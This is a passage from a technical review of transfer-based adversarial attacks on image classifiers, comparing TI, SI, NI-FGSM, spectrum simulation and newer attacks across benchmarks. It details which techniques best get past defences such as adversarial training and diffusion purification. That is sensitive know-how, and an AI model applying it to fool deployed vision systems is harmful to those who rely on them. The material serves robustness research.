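These figures assume a complete bell curve, but the actual kernel stops seven pixels from the centre. This hardly affects the narrower curve. The wider curve's weight at the edge is still 22% of its weight at the centre, so cutting it off there moves its halfway point from 22 pixels to about 19.

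### What the sign step restores

The sign step after smoothing restores the lost amplitude, so the kernel affects the result only by changing which frequencies dominate the sign.

Suppose a row of the gradient contains a fine wave with a wavelength of 4 pixels and an amplitude of 10, and a broad wave with a wavelength of 24 pixels and an amplitude of 1. Without smoothing, the fine wave determines nearly every sign. The narrower kernel reduces the fine wave's amplitude to about 0.01 and the broad wave's to 0.83, so the signs then follow the broad wave. If the gradient had contained only the fine wave, the sign step would have restored it to full strength.

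The sign step also creates new high frequencies. A smooth wave 24 pixels long turns into a square wave, with 12 pixels raised by the full step and the next 12 lowered by it. The jumps between the blocks add shorter waves, which hold roughly a fifth of the square wave's energy. The strongest of these is 8 pixels long and has about a third of the main wave's amplitude. The perturbation is still smoother than one from an unfiltered gradient, but it isn't strictly limited to low frequencies. An iterated attack adds up several sign patterns that switch at slightly different places, which softens some of the jumps.

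### Invariance or smoothing

The two explanations of TI lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | If invariance to shifts explains the gain | If smoothing explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove fine detail by a method that has nothing to do with shifts | No particular reason for transfer to improve | Transfer improves in much the same way |
| Compare defended and undefended targets | Gains wherever the target relies on different regions | Gains mainly on targets that remove or ignore fine detail |
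| Compute gradients on images that are actually shifted | At least as good as the kernel | No better than the kernel |

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested the first two predictions without shifted copies. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a picture as a sum of cosine waves without losing information, to restrict the momentum attack's perturbation to some of those waves. One version kept the 128 by 128 lowest-frequency coefficients out of 299 by 299, about 18%. Others kept the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies.

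Restricting a perturbation to any set of frequencies leaves fewer values to optimise, which might by itself reduce overfitting. If that explained the improvement, all the versions should have improved, but the low-frequency version always did better than the others. In untargeted attacks, it also transferred far better than the unrestricted attack to a network hardened by ensemble adversarial training, both alone and behind the input-cleaning steps of the top four defences of 2017. Blurring the perturbation with a 7 by 7 Gaussian filter produced the same pattern, as did shrinking and re-enlarging it.

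The restriction didn't improve transfer between undefended networks, and it weakened white-box attacks on them. This matches the 2019 TI-DIM results, where the kernel made little difference on average among the four undefended networks that also served as surrogates.

The cut-off in these tests was milder than TI's. Keeping 128 of 299 frequencies along each axis removes only waves shorter than about 4.7 pixels, whereas even the narrower TI kernel halves the amplitude of 12-pixel waves. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing the finest detail.

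Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences had made the networks less vulnerable to high frequencies but hardly less vulnerable to low ones. They left open whether robustness to low frequencies is inherently difficult or whether adversarial training produces few low-frequency examples. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels across. Adversarial images made on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misled another 38.1% of the time when the attack could use all frequencies, 28.8% when it could use only the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies, and 20.0% when it could use only the lowest 4 by 4.

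TA-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of transfer attacks, found that shifting the input works better than convolving the gradient with a kernel, so real shifts have a benefit that the kernel doesn't reproduce. This supports shifting the input, but it doesn't show that the kernel works by imitating shifts. Smoothing is the better-supported explanation of how the kernel works.

### Smoothing before TI-FGSM

Attackers were smoothing gradients before the translation-invariant derivation appeared. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes the winning entry in the targeted track of a competition on adversarial attacks. The entry applied a Gaussian filter to the gradient as regularisation, to discourage overfitting. The development tests used Inception v3 and four adversarially trained networks as surrogates, while the final entry used five adversarially trained networks. The perturbation budget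 was 32, twice the usual size.

With ten steps, smoothing raised the targeted success rate on NASNet, an undefended network outside the ensemble, from 0.12% to 29.6%. Against the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, it raised the rate from 0% to 62.9%, although at least one of the classifiers inside that defence was also a surrogate. The rate on the surrogate Inception v3 stayed near 100%. Random resizing alone reached 0.86% on NASNet in ten steps and needed 1,000 steps to reach 71.5%. Sharma and colleagues called the effectiveness of smoothing "not well-understood".

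The NASNet result shows that smoothing can help against an undefended target too. It doesn't contradict the 2019 finding, because four of the five surrogates were adversarially trained. The targeted setting may also matter, because a targeted attack has more opportunity to fit details of the surrogate, so regularisation could be more useful.

Also in 2018, Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, rewarded smoothness in the attack's objective instead of filtering the gradient. Leaving out a separate term that changes the network's internal features, their attack maximises

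J(x′, y) + η · Σᵢ |Rᵢ(x′ − x)|

Here Rᵢ is the average of the perturbation over a small square around position i, and η sets the weight of the smoothness term. The term is larger when neighbouring pixel values change in the same direction. For example, changes of +16, +16 and +16 average 16, while +16, −16 and +16 average 5.3. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a network's convolutional layers average neighbouring values, so fine detail in a perturbation fades from layer to layer.

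They tested the smoothness term on its own, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Compared with plain I-FGSM, it lowered the accuracy of all four adversarially trained targets and of an undefended ResNet. It was slightly less effective against the undefended Inception v4 and Inception ResNet v2, and it weakened the attack on the surrogate. This again suggests that smoothing mainly helps against hardened networks, even without shifts.

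The best amount of smoothing depends on where the attack applies it. Zhou and colleagues got their best results with a 3 by 3 square, and larger squares did slightly worse on every model. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) used a trained network to generate perturbations, then blurred them, and also found that a kernel of size 3 worked best against adversarially trained models. TI's success rates, by contrast, levelled off only when the kernel size reached about 15. This may be because TI smooths before the sign step, and the sign step restores the amplitude that a wide kernel removes.

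### Defences that remove fine detail

Query attacks provide evidence about the defences without relying on a surrogate. One such attack, the boundary attack, starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original by trying random changes and checking the target's answer each time. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted these changes to low frequencies, which cut the median number of queries on an undefended ResNet-50 from 4,020 to 1,128.

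They then put JPEG compression in front of the network. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress, but the low-frequency version reached a small perturbation after 30,000 queries. The same happened when the defence stored each colour value in only three bits. The attack had no surrogate to overfit, so its advantage must come from how the network and the defence treat different frequencies. *Guessing Smart* (2018) searched with smooth random patterns on the similar rationale that the leading defences filter high-frequency noise.

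The low-frequency advantage on the undefended ResNet-50 is compatible with the transfer results because random-search and gradient attacks start with different information. Random fine noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so restricting a random search to broad patterns avoids many wasted queries. A gradient attack computes which fine changes are harmful, and smoothing removes some of them. When Guo and colleagues also restricted the gradient-based Carlini and Wagner attack to one sixty-fourth of the dimensions, it still succeeded every time, but its mean squared change was about 2.5 times as large.

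In the four-surrogate tests by Dong and colleagues, the kernel added about 25 points to DIM's success rate against the learned denoiser but less than one point against JPEG compression. If TI worked simply by getting past filters, JPEG compression should be one of the defences on which it helps most.

In *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) obtained a similar result with a stronger attack that combined momentum, random resizing, scaled copies and their own method of altering the image's spectrum. The table gives success rates from Inception v3 with and without a kernel of length 7.

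| Defence | Without the kernel | With the kernel | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened Inception ResNet v2 | 64.8% | 77.9% | +13.1 |
| Learned denoiser (HGD) | 71.1% | 81.1% | +10.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 68.9% | 77.6% | +8.7 |
| Third-place entry of 2017 | 77.4% | 83.3% | +5.9 |
| Purifying network (NRP) | 52.3% | 55.1% | +2.8 |
| JPEG compression | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | 72.6% | 71.0% | −1.6 |

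The four largest gains in the table are against the hardened network and the three competition entries, all of which included adversarially trained classifiers. Attacks on JPEG compression succeeded often even without the kernel, which suggests that this defence used a classifier without adversarial training. The benefit of smoothing therefore seems to depend more on adversarial training than on whether the defence filters the image. Strong filtering probably matters too. In 2019, the kernel added 20 points to DIM's success rate, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, against total variance minimisation, which rebuilds a smoother image.

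Adversarial training also changes the spectrum of a network's gradients. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compared perturbations from an ordinary ImageNet network with those from an adversarially trained one, and found that the latter had more energy at low frequencies. An attacker with an undefended surrogate therefore starts with a gradient that has too much fine detail for an adversarially trained target, and the kernel may bring the two spectra closer. Comparing the cosine similarity of the two networks' gradients before and after smoothing would test this.

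### Patch-wise I-FGSM: passing the excess to neighbours

Patch-wise I-FGSM, from 2020, makes neighbouring pixel values change together without filtering the gradient. With an amplification factor of 10, its step is 16 instead of the standard 1.6, so a pixel value can reach its limit in one step. If later steps push the value past that limit, ordinary clipping would discard the excess. Patch-wise I-FGSM instead uses a small kernel to push nearby pixels in the direction of the excess.

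The resulting perturbation contains patches in which neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, which shifts it towards lower frequencies. TI averages gradient entries whether or not any pixel has reached its limit, while the patch-wise attack redistributes only the change that would exceed the limit. Long and colleagues say the patch-wise attack is meant to better cover the discriminative region, the part of the image on which the classification depends. They used a kernel of length 3 against undefended networks and 7 against defences.

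In tests with Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target, the patch-wise attack succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% for MI-FGSM. Combined with TI and random resizing, it averaged 43.7% over nine defences, compared with 39.0% for TI-DIM. The combined attack did better than TI-DIM against randomised smoothing (74.9% vs 55.8%) and the purifying network (37.0% vs 22.0%), but worse against JPEG compression (47.6% vs 56.7%). With four surrogates, the two attacks' averages were almost equal, at 72.3% and 72.6%.

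### Spectrum simulation: randomising the input

Long and colleagues proposed a different cause of overfitting from the one behind TI. They argued that models tend to use similar regions of a picture, because the main object is in the same place for every model, but different frequencies. To examine this, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's DCT coefficients instead of its pixels. The averaged maps of these gradients differed considerably among three undefended networks and one hardened network. Their argument doesn't directly contradict Dong and colleagues, who also found similar regions among undefended networks and claimed a difference only for defended ones.

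Their attack, spectrum simulation, imitates models with different frequency preferences by randomly changing the image's spectrum. At each step, it does the following:

1. It adds Gaussian noise to the current image, with a standard deviation equal to the budget of 16.
2. It converts the noisy image into DCT coefficients.
3. It multiplies every coefficient by its own random number between 0.5 and 1.5.
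4. It converts the result back into an image and computes the surrogate's gradient with respect to the original pixels.
5. It repeats this 20 times, averages the gradients and takes the usual sign step.

In symbols, the altered image is

T(x) = IDCT( DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

where ξ is the noise, M holds the random multipliers, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and IDCT converts coefficients back into pixels.

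Smoothing a gradient and randomising an input's spectrum are different operations, although both involve frequency. TI computes the gradient on the unaltered image and then weakens its high frequencies by a fixed factor. Spectrum simulation changes the image first, so the surrogate responds to a different picture each time. By the chain rule, the random multipliers then also apply to the returning gradient:

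DCT(∇ₓJ(T(x), y)) = M ⊙ DCT(D(T(x)))

D is again the surrogate's gradient at the image it receives. The multipliers average 1 at every frequency, so the attack has no built-in preference for broad patterns. If D were identical for all 20 copies, averaging would typically leave each coefficient within about 6% of its original value, and the attack would be almost the same as I-FGSM. Nearly all the benefit must therefore come from differences in D between copies, as with SI's scaled copies.

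With momentum, spectrum simulation transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for SI-NI-FGSM. Spectrum simulation used 20 gradients per step, four times as many as SI-NI-FGSM. The extra computation doesn't explain the whole difference, because the variance-tuning attack, with 20 sampled images per step, reached only 75.0%.

Long and colleagues also removed the DCT and applied the same random operations directly to the pixels. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, this lowered average success by 15 points, which is good evidence that working in the frequency domain matters. Both the noise and the random multipliers helped the attack. Splitting the image into small blocks before the transform, as JPEG does, gave worse results than transforming the whole image.

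The table of defences also shows that smoothing helps even when an attack already randomises the spectrum. Adding the kernel to an attack that included spectrum simulation gained 13 points against the hardened Inception ResNet v2. If spectrum simulation worked mainly by removing fine detail, further smoothing should have added much less.

### Mixed inputs and edge filters

An attack can also vary the spectrum by mixing in content from other images. Admix adds a small portion of another image, and therefore its frequencies, to the input while keeping the original label. Mixed-frequency inputs combine selected frequencies from different images, such as the broad shapes of one and the fine detail of another. Both methods aim to vary the surrogate's response, so they are closer to spectrum simulation than to TI. In tests by Long and colleagues with Inception v3 as the surrogate, Admix combined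 with TI-DIM averaged a 66.1% success rate against the nine defences, and spectrum simulation combined with TI-DIM averaged 74.7%.

More recent work suggests that high-frequency patterns can also transfer well. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) started from classic edge detectors, which respond to abrupt changes in an image and suppress gradual ones, and optimised them to mislead classifiers. The resulting 3 by 3 filters produce a perturbation in a single pass over the image, without computing a gradient for it. The attacks succeeded 30% to 80% of the time, depending on the network, and transferred well between models. The learned filters still shared structures with classic image filters. If they also still emphasise fine detail, as edge detectors do, the result would fit the 2019 finding that undefended networks share weaknesses well beyond the low frequencies.

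## 2023 to 2026: what controlled comparisons found

Most of the scores so far come from papers that introduced an attack and compared it with a few earlier ones. The researchers chose their own surrogates, targets and number of gradients per step, and each of these choices can affect the score as much as the attack does. Since 2023, several groups have run many attacks under the same conditions. Their results support TI and SI in some settings but show little benefit from the Nesterov look-ahead.

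### TA-Bench: ten networks as surrogate and target

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TA-Bench, a benchmark covering more than 30 attacks. It tested them on ten networks: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Each network served in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. The perturbation budget was 8, half the usual size, and each attack took 100 steps of size 1.

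TA-Bench used 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten networks classified correctly before the attack, so existing errors couldn't count as successes. It reports the targets' accuracy instead of the attack's success rate, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. Plain I-FGSM left the targets with 91.58% accuracy, averaged over the ten surrogates.

Li and colleagues also preprocessed each image for the target network, usually by resizing it and cropping the centre, which many earlier papers had not done. The target networks' average accuracy on I-FGSM images generated with ResNet-50 was 86.16% without this preprocessing and 87.79% with it, so those earlier papers probably overstated transfer slightly.

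They then searched for the best combination of input changes and optimiser, allowing one gradient per step. The winning attack did the following at each step:

1. It added random noise to the image.
2. It removed the perturbation from a random half of the image's patches.
3. It resized and padded the image, as in DIM.
4. It shifted the image by up to three pixels.
5. It computed one gradient and updated the image using a form of momentum.

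This combination cut the targets' accuracy to 42.42%, but the result still depended heavily on the surrogate. Accuracy fell to 32.74% with the vision transformer ViT-B, but only to 58.62% with Inception v3. Inception v3, which most earlier experiments on TI and SI had used, was the weakest of the ten surrogates.

### Shifts and scaled copies in TA-Bench

The fourth step above is the operation that TI's kernel was meant to approximate. Li and colleagues found it more effective than a 7 by 7 Gaussian kernel, but they don't give scores for the comparison. Their search also used only undefended targets, where the kernel had never helped much, so the finding doesn't show that shifts would beat the kernel against defended models.

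Adding SI to the best combination weakened it, raising the targets' average accuracy from 42.42% to 43.28%. (The second figure is the average of the ten scores in the detailed results; the main text gives 43.12%.) SI weakened the attack with seven surrogates and strengthened it with three. Accuracy rose from 35.70% to 42.92% with ResNet-50 but fell from 52.98% to 44.00% with EfficientNetV2-M, another convolutional network.

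Li and colleagues suggest that scaling and patch removal together change the image too much for the surrogate to process it like a normal image. To keep the amount of computation equal, they also modified SI to use one randomly chosen scaled copy per step, whereas the original averages the gradients of five.

This also changes how the copies are weighted. In the original attack, the factor 1/2ⁱ reduces the influence of the faintest copies. If each step uses a single copy and momentum then normalises its gradient, the factor cancels out, so a copy with a sixteenth of the original contrast counts as much as the full image. TA-Bench therefore tested scaling as a random change to the input, and its result is weak evidence about the averaged version. Even in this form, adding SI to plain I-FGSM lowered accuracy from 91.58% to 88.26%.

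### Splitting the 2026 averages

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests TI, SI and DIM on top of MI-FGSM, so comparing each with MI-FGSM isolates the effect of the addition. The benchmark's reported average covers 13 models, including the surrogate, ResNet-50, which all these attacks fool nearly every time, and it mixes defended and undefended targets. The last two columns below, calculated from the published scores, leave out the surrogate and separate defended from undefended targets.

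| Attack | Published average | Seven undefended targets | Five defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0% | 37.6% | 31.4% |
| MI-FGSM with TI | 38.8% | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| MI-FGSM with SI | 47.9% | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| MI-FGSM with DIM | 49.6% | 50.9% | 38.1% |

Adding the kernel to MI-FGSM gains 6 percentage points on defended targets but loses 3 on undefended ones, so the published average rises by only half a point. The next table gives the change for each target in percentage points.

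| Target | MI-FGSM | Change with TI | Change with SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 0.0 | +12.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | −6.5 | +11.0 |
| Inception v3 | 37.4% | +1.5 | +14.7 |
| ViT | 14.5% | +0.8 | +10.0 |
| PiT | 22.5% | −6.0 | +14.4 |
| Visformer | 26.2% | −3.0 | +21.9 |
| Swin | 28.1% | −9.1 | +15.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Learned denoiser (HGD) | 17.9% | +7.5 | +17.7 |
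| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | +5.1 | +0.9 |
| Purifying network (NRP) | 58.5% | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| Diffusion purification (DiffPure) | 13.3% | +19.0 | +4.4 |

The first three targets are convolutional networks and the next four are vision transformers. SI helps on every target, by at least 10 points on each undefended one. Among the defended targets, the denoiser accounts for most of SI's gain.

Nearly two-thirds of TI's gain on defended targets comes from DiffPure, where TI raises the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%. DiffPure adds noise to the image before rebuilding it, which should mask a fine perturbation more easily than a broad one. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, and TI gains more against it than SI does. Both results are consistent with the kernel acting as a low-pass filter.

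TI's success rate falls most on Swin, from 28.1% to 19.0%. The rate on ViT rises slightly, so the drop isn't typical of vision transformers. Wang and colleagues note that attacks such as TI can perform differently on defended and undefended models, but they don't explain the drop on Swin.

The patch-wise attack, which also makes neighbouring pixels change together, shows the same pattern in this benchmark. It reaches 38.3% on DiffPure, 25 points more than MI-FGSM, but 20.6% on Swin, almost 8 points less. The two methods smooth the perturbation in different ways, so the smoothness itself probably causes both the gains and the losses.

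### Targets that lose fine detail

An independent test suggests that whether a model has a defence isn't the important distinction. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 networks of four types, using a budget of 16 and usually 40 steps. They compared TI with plain PGD, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The scores below are fooling rates, calculated only on images that misled the surrogate.

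| Target | PGD | TI |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.9% | 31.2% |
| Swin | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| ViT, small version | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Dynamic network based on ResNet-50, 96-pixel regions | 7.7% | 23.7% |
| Dynamic network based on ResNet-50, 128-pixel regions | 10.1% | 27.6% |
| Dynamic network based on DenseNet-121, 96-pixel regions | 7.3% | 26.6% |

TI more than doubles the rate on all three dynamic networks, even though they have no defence. These networks first classify a shrunken copy of the picture and examine regions at full resolution only if the first result is uncertain. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, so a perturbation made of fine detail may largely disappear before the network processes it. This would explain the large gains, but Yu and colleagues didn't test it. The scores for Swin and ViT are low, but they change in the same directions as in the 2026 benchmark.

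### Floors and kernel length

The averages for defended targets in the 2026 benchmark understate the differences between attacks, because two of the five models probably have high floors, nearly 40% for the adversarially trained model and about 26% for randomised smoothing. Without these two models, MI-FGSM averages 29.9%, NI-FGSM 29.5%, TI 38.1% and SI 37.9%.

But leaving out randomised smoothing hides one of TI's advantages. Suppose the smoothed model misclassifies 26.2% of images without an attack, the same as I-FGSM's score against it, and that those images stay misclassified under attack. Then TI fooled the model on about 8.5% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, compared with 2.8% for SI and 1.6% for MI-FGSM. All three shares are small, but TI's is about three times SI's.

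The kernel length is another source of uncertainty. Dong and colleagues had varied it with the type of target, while Wang and colleagues give the attack's detailed settings only in their published code. Wang and colleagues also shrank the images to 224 pixels across, so a kernel of a given length covers about a third more of the image's width than it would at 299 pixels. A longer kernel might have increased both the gains on defended targets and the losses on the others.

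At each length, Wang and colleagues tested the same images on both kinds of target, as an attacker who doesn't know the defence would have to. This fills a gap in the 2019 experiments. The kernel is worth using if the target probably removes fine detail, but otherwise it can weaken the attack.

### What five copies buy

SI improves MI-FGSM more than TI does on undefended targets, but it computes five gradients per step where TI computes one. DIM also computes one gradient per step, and it averages about two points higher than SI on both undefended and defended targets. SI beats DIM on only one of the 12 targets, the purifying network (60.3% against 58.3%).

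In the same benchmark, DEM improves on DIM by averaging the gradients of several copies resized by different factors, which raises the published average from 49.6% to 68.1%. Some later attacks that also use several transformed copies score lower than DEM. SI does improve on MI-FGSM, but these results give no reason to prefer scaled copies to resized ones.

### The look-ahead under equal conditions

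NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM take the same amount of computation, so they are easy to compare fairly. In the 2026 benchmark, NI-FGSM leads by 3.3 points on undefended targets and has no lead on defended ones. Most of the lead comes from VGG-16 (8.6 points) and MobileNet-v2 (5.9 points), which are convolutional networks like the surrogate. On the four vision transformers, the lead averages less than 2 points.

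In TA-Bench, the lead disappears. Li and colleagues kept the other parts of their best combination fixed and changed only the momentum rule:

| Momentum rule | Average accuracy of the targets |
|---|---|
| Pre-gradient momentum | 42.42% |
| Nesterov look-ahead (NI) | 42.45% |
| Ordinary momentum (MI) | 42.46% |

Pre-gradient momentum computes the look-ahead point from the previous step's gradient instead of the running total of past gradients. Li and colleagues abbreviate it as PI-FGSM, but Wang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the unrelated patch-wise attack.

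The comparison used ten surrogates, nine targets for each and 5,000 images, so the whole range in the table amounts to about 180 of 450,000 classifications. Without the other components, NI did slightly worse than MI, leaving accuracy at 87.79%, compared with 87.64% for MI. Yu and colleagues also found little difference with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The two attacks were within 1.5 points of each other on all 17 other networks, and each led on about half.

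The number of steps may explain why only the 2026 benchmark shows a lead for NI-FGSM. Lin and colleagues found that it needs fewer iterations than MI-FGSM to reach the same success rate. That would help in a ten-step attack but matter little after 40 or 100 steps. The implementation may also matter, since the two attacks should tie in any code that divides by the true L1 norm.

The Nesterov look-ahead can also make attacks less successful. *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* reports results for four recent attacks, each run with ordinary momentum and with the look-ahead, using Inception v3 as the surrogate and ten steps. Averaged over eight targets, the look-ahead lowered the success rates of all four attacks by 2 to 9 percentage points.

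All four attacks average the gradients of 20 transformed images at each step. This probably makes successive gradients more alike, so the running total grows faster and the look-ahead jumps further. The attack may then compute its gradients too far from the current image for them to be useful. The experiments don't test this explanation, but they show that a change that improves plain I-FGSM doesn't necessarily improve a stronger attack.

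### Variance tuning

Several stronger attacks keep the idea of averaging but choose different points at which to compute the gradients. Variance tuning samples random points around the current image and computes

V(x) = (average gradient around x) − ∇ₓJ(x, y)

It then adds V to the current gradient. As Wang and colleagues write the update, both terms come from the same image, so the gradient at that image cancels:

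∇ₓJ(x, y) + V(x) = average gradient around x

In this form, variance tuning is the averaging over noisy copies that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2018, with momentum added and a different kind of noise. *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* instead describes the correction as coming from previous iterations. The cancellation is then only approximate, because the image has changed since the attack computed V.

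Li and colleagues tested whether the correction in variance tuning helps beyond averaging gradients. Variance tuning computes about 20 gradients per step, so they compared it with a baseline that adds random noise to the image and averages the same number of gradients. The baseline lowered the target models' accuracy more than variance tuning did. They concluded that the benefit probably comes from changing the input and averaging the gradients rather than from the variance correction.

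The evidence on variance tuning as a whole is mixed. In the 2026 benchmark, it beat MI-FGSM on all 12 targets and raised the published average from 38.3% to 52.7%. In tests by Yu and colleagues, which used the same type of surrogate, it did worse than MI-FGSM on 16 of 17 targets. On VGG-16, for example, it scored 56.9%, compared with 62.0% for MI-FGSM. The two studies used different numbers of steps and may have used different noise levels, so it is unclear which result is typical.

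### Searching for flat maxima

Ordinary attacks search for an image with high loss on the surrogate, while flat-maximum attacks search for one whose loss also stays high under small changes. Suppose one candidate image has a loss of 9 that falls to 2 after a small change, and another has a loss of 7 that falls only to 6. An ordinary attack selects the first image. If the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted slightly, the first image may have a loss of 2 on the target and the second a loss of 6.

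The PGN attack penalises steep slopes. In its simplest form, the objective is

maximise J(x, y) − λ · ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty involves the Hessian, which is too large to compute for an image. PGN approximates its effect by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. Let g(x) be the gradient at x, u the direction of that gradient scaled to length 1, and h a small distance. The update direction becomes

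(1 − δ) · g(x) + δ · g(x − h·u),  where δ = λ/h

The penalty therefore becomes a weighted average of the gradient at the current image and the gradient a short step downhill. The objective differs from Wu and colleagues', but both methods combine gradients from neighbouring points.

MEF, the strongest gradient-based attack in the 2026 benchmark, tries to raise the lowest loss in the neighbourhood:

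maximise  min J(x′, y)  over points x′ near x

The method samples nearby points to estimate where the loss is lowest, and reuses gradients to save computation. This goes further than averaging the loss, because the average can be high even when the loss is low at a few points.

PGN and MEF have published averages of 70.6% and 77.5%, but flatness may not account for all of their success. The GNP attack also penalises gradient size and approximates the penalty in a similar way, but averages only 43.6%. The difference may come from how many nearby points each attack samples, or from other settings.

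### Changing parts of the picture separately

DIM and SI apply one change to the whole picture. More recent attacks change different parts in different ways:

- SIA splits the image into blocks and applies a different random transformation to each.
- BSR shuffles the blocks and rotates them.
- DeCoWA warps the image elastically, stretching some areas and compressing others.

*Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* tested BSR by splitting each image into a two-by-two grid, rotating each block by up to 24 degrees, and averaging over 20 altered images per step. Unlike resizing the whole image, this changes how the parts of an object relate to each other.

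The reasoning resembles the original argument for TI. Wang and colleagues describe DeCoWA as imitating the way different models focus on different regions, and BSR as making the surrogate's heat maps more consistent. Shuffling the blocks alters an image much more than the translations TI's kernel covers, because it changes where an object's features appear and what surrounds them.

OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations of the image and accumulates the gradients. Its untargeted average of 91.2% is the highest in the benchmark. The table splits the published averages as before.

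| Attack | Published average | Seven undefended targets | Five defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance tuning with momentum | 52.7% | 54.6% | 40.8% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 75.7% | 57.8% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| SIA | 71.1% | 81.0% | 51.7% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 84.5% | 54.3% |
| DeCoWA | 74.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

All seven beat TI and SI on both kinds of target. On DiffPure, however, TI's 32.3% is higher than SIA's 27.8% and about level with BSR's 32.4%, although TI needs only one gradient per step. OPS reaches 88.9% on the same defence.

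Targeted attacks help check whether these scores reflect real success against the adversarially trained model. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label, so an ordinary mistake on a clean image rarely counts. On this model, BSR scored 44.8% in the untargeted test but 0.0% in the targeted one, DeCoWA scored 50.5% and 0.1%, and OPS scored 60.9% and 45.2%. Targeted attacks are much harder, so the low scores don't prove that BSR and DeCoWA had no untargeted effect. But mistakes the model already makes on clean images can't explain OPS's targeted score.

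### Moving the object: the 2025 work on spatial invariance

TI's derivation started from shifted copies and then replaced them with a kernel. *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* returns to moving the picture itself. Its attack, SID, makes 20 altered images per step:

1. It divides the image into four blocks. With probability one half, it blends a block with a small copy of the whole image, or combines the block's broad shapes with the small copy's fine detail.
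2. It randomly flips the image or its blocks from left to right.
3. It shrinks the result by up to 10% and pads it back to full size at a random position.
4. It computes the gradient of each altered image, averages all 20 and updates the image with momentum.

On a 299-pixel image, the third step can move the content by up to about 30 pixels, whereas a 7 by 7 kernel reaches three pixels in each direction. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, SID averaged 80.1% over eight targets, SIA 72.1% and BSR 69.1%, all using 20 images per step. TI averaged 36.3%, but it used one gradient per step.

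To control for the effect of the extra gradients, the paper gave DIM the same number of transformed images as SID and compared it with a version of SID that shrank and moved the image but did no blending. This version of SID still transferred better to several models, so varying the size systematically seems to help beyond the extra averaging.

The paper also added TI's 7 by 7 kernel to SID, which shows whether smoothing still helps an attack that already moves the picture.

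| Target | SID | SID with TI |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.0% | 87.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 95.7% | 92.4% |
| ViT-B | 58.1% | 64.3% |
| Hardened Inception v3 (three-model ensemble) | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| Hardened Inception v3 (four-model ensemble) | 73.6% | 81.7% |
| Hardened Inception ResNet v2 | 52.8% | 70.1% |

The kernel lowers the attack's success rate on all four ordinary convolutional networks and raises it on the vision transformer and the three hardened networks. If the kernel worked mainly by imitating shifts, it should add little to an attack that already shifts the image much further. Its gain of 17 points on the hardened Inception ResNet v2 supports gradient smoothing as the explanation more than it supports imitated shifts.

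Adding SI raised the average over the eight targets from 83.2% to 89.2%, with gains on every target. In TA-Bench, by contrast, using one scaled copy per step weakened the best combination. Scaled copies may help mainly when the attack averages them, which could explain the difference, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

### Unequal comparisons

Wang and colleagues found that several attacks score below earlier ones they should have beaten. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign step with a smoother function, averages 36.3%, less than MI-FGSM. AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts the momentum and step size, averages 39.9%, slightly less than NI-FGSM and well below variance tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to papers that left out relevant baselines. They also object to comparing input transformations with gradient-based attacks, because the transformations tend to score higher and the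 two can be combined.

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within a category, but this doesn't equalise the computation. MI-FGSM and variance tuning are both gradient-based, yet variance tuning computes roughly 20 times as many gradients. Wang and colleagues recognise this and ask future papers to report how much computation an attack uses, but their own tables give only success rates. Their ranking therefore doesn't show which attacks make the best use of a given number of gradients.

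Li and colleagues dealt with this by giving baselines the same number of gradients. Besides variance tuning, they tested an attack based on integrated gradients and one that reduces interactions between parts of the perturbation. Simple averaging over similarly altered inputs beat both.

They also found that a weak baseline can exaggerate an attack's value. Adding NAA, which targets the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's prediction, to I-FGSM lowered the targets' accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%. But adding it to the best combination of input changes gave no further benefit, with accuracy at 42.60%, compared with 42.42% without it.

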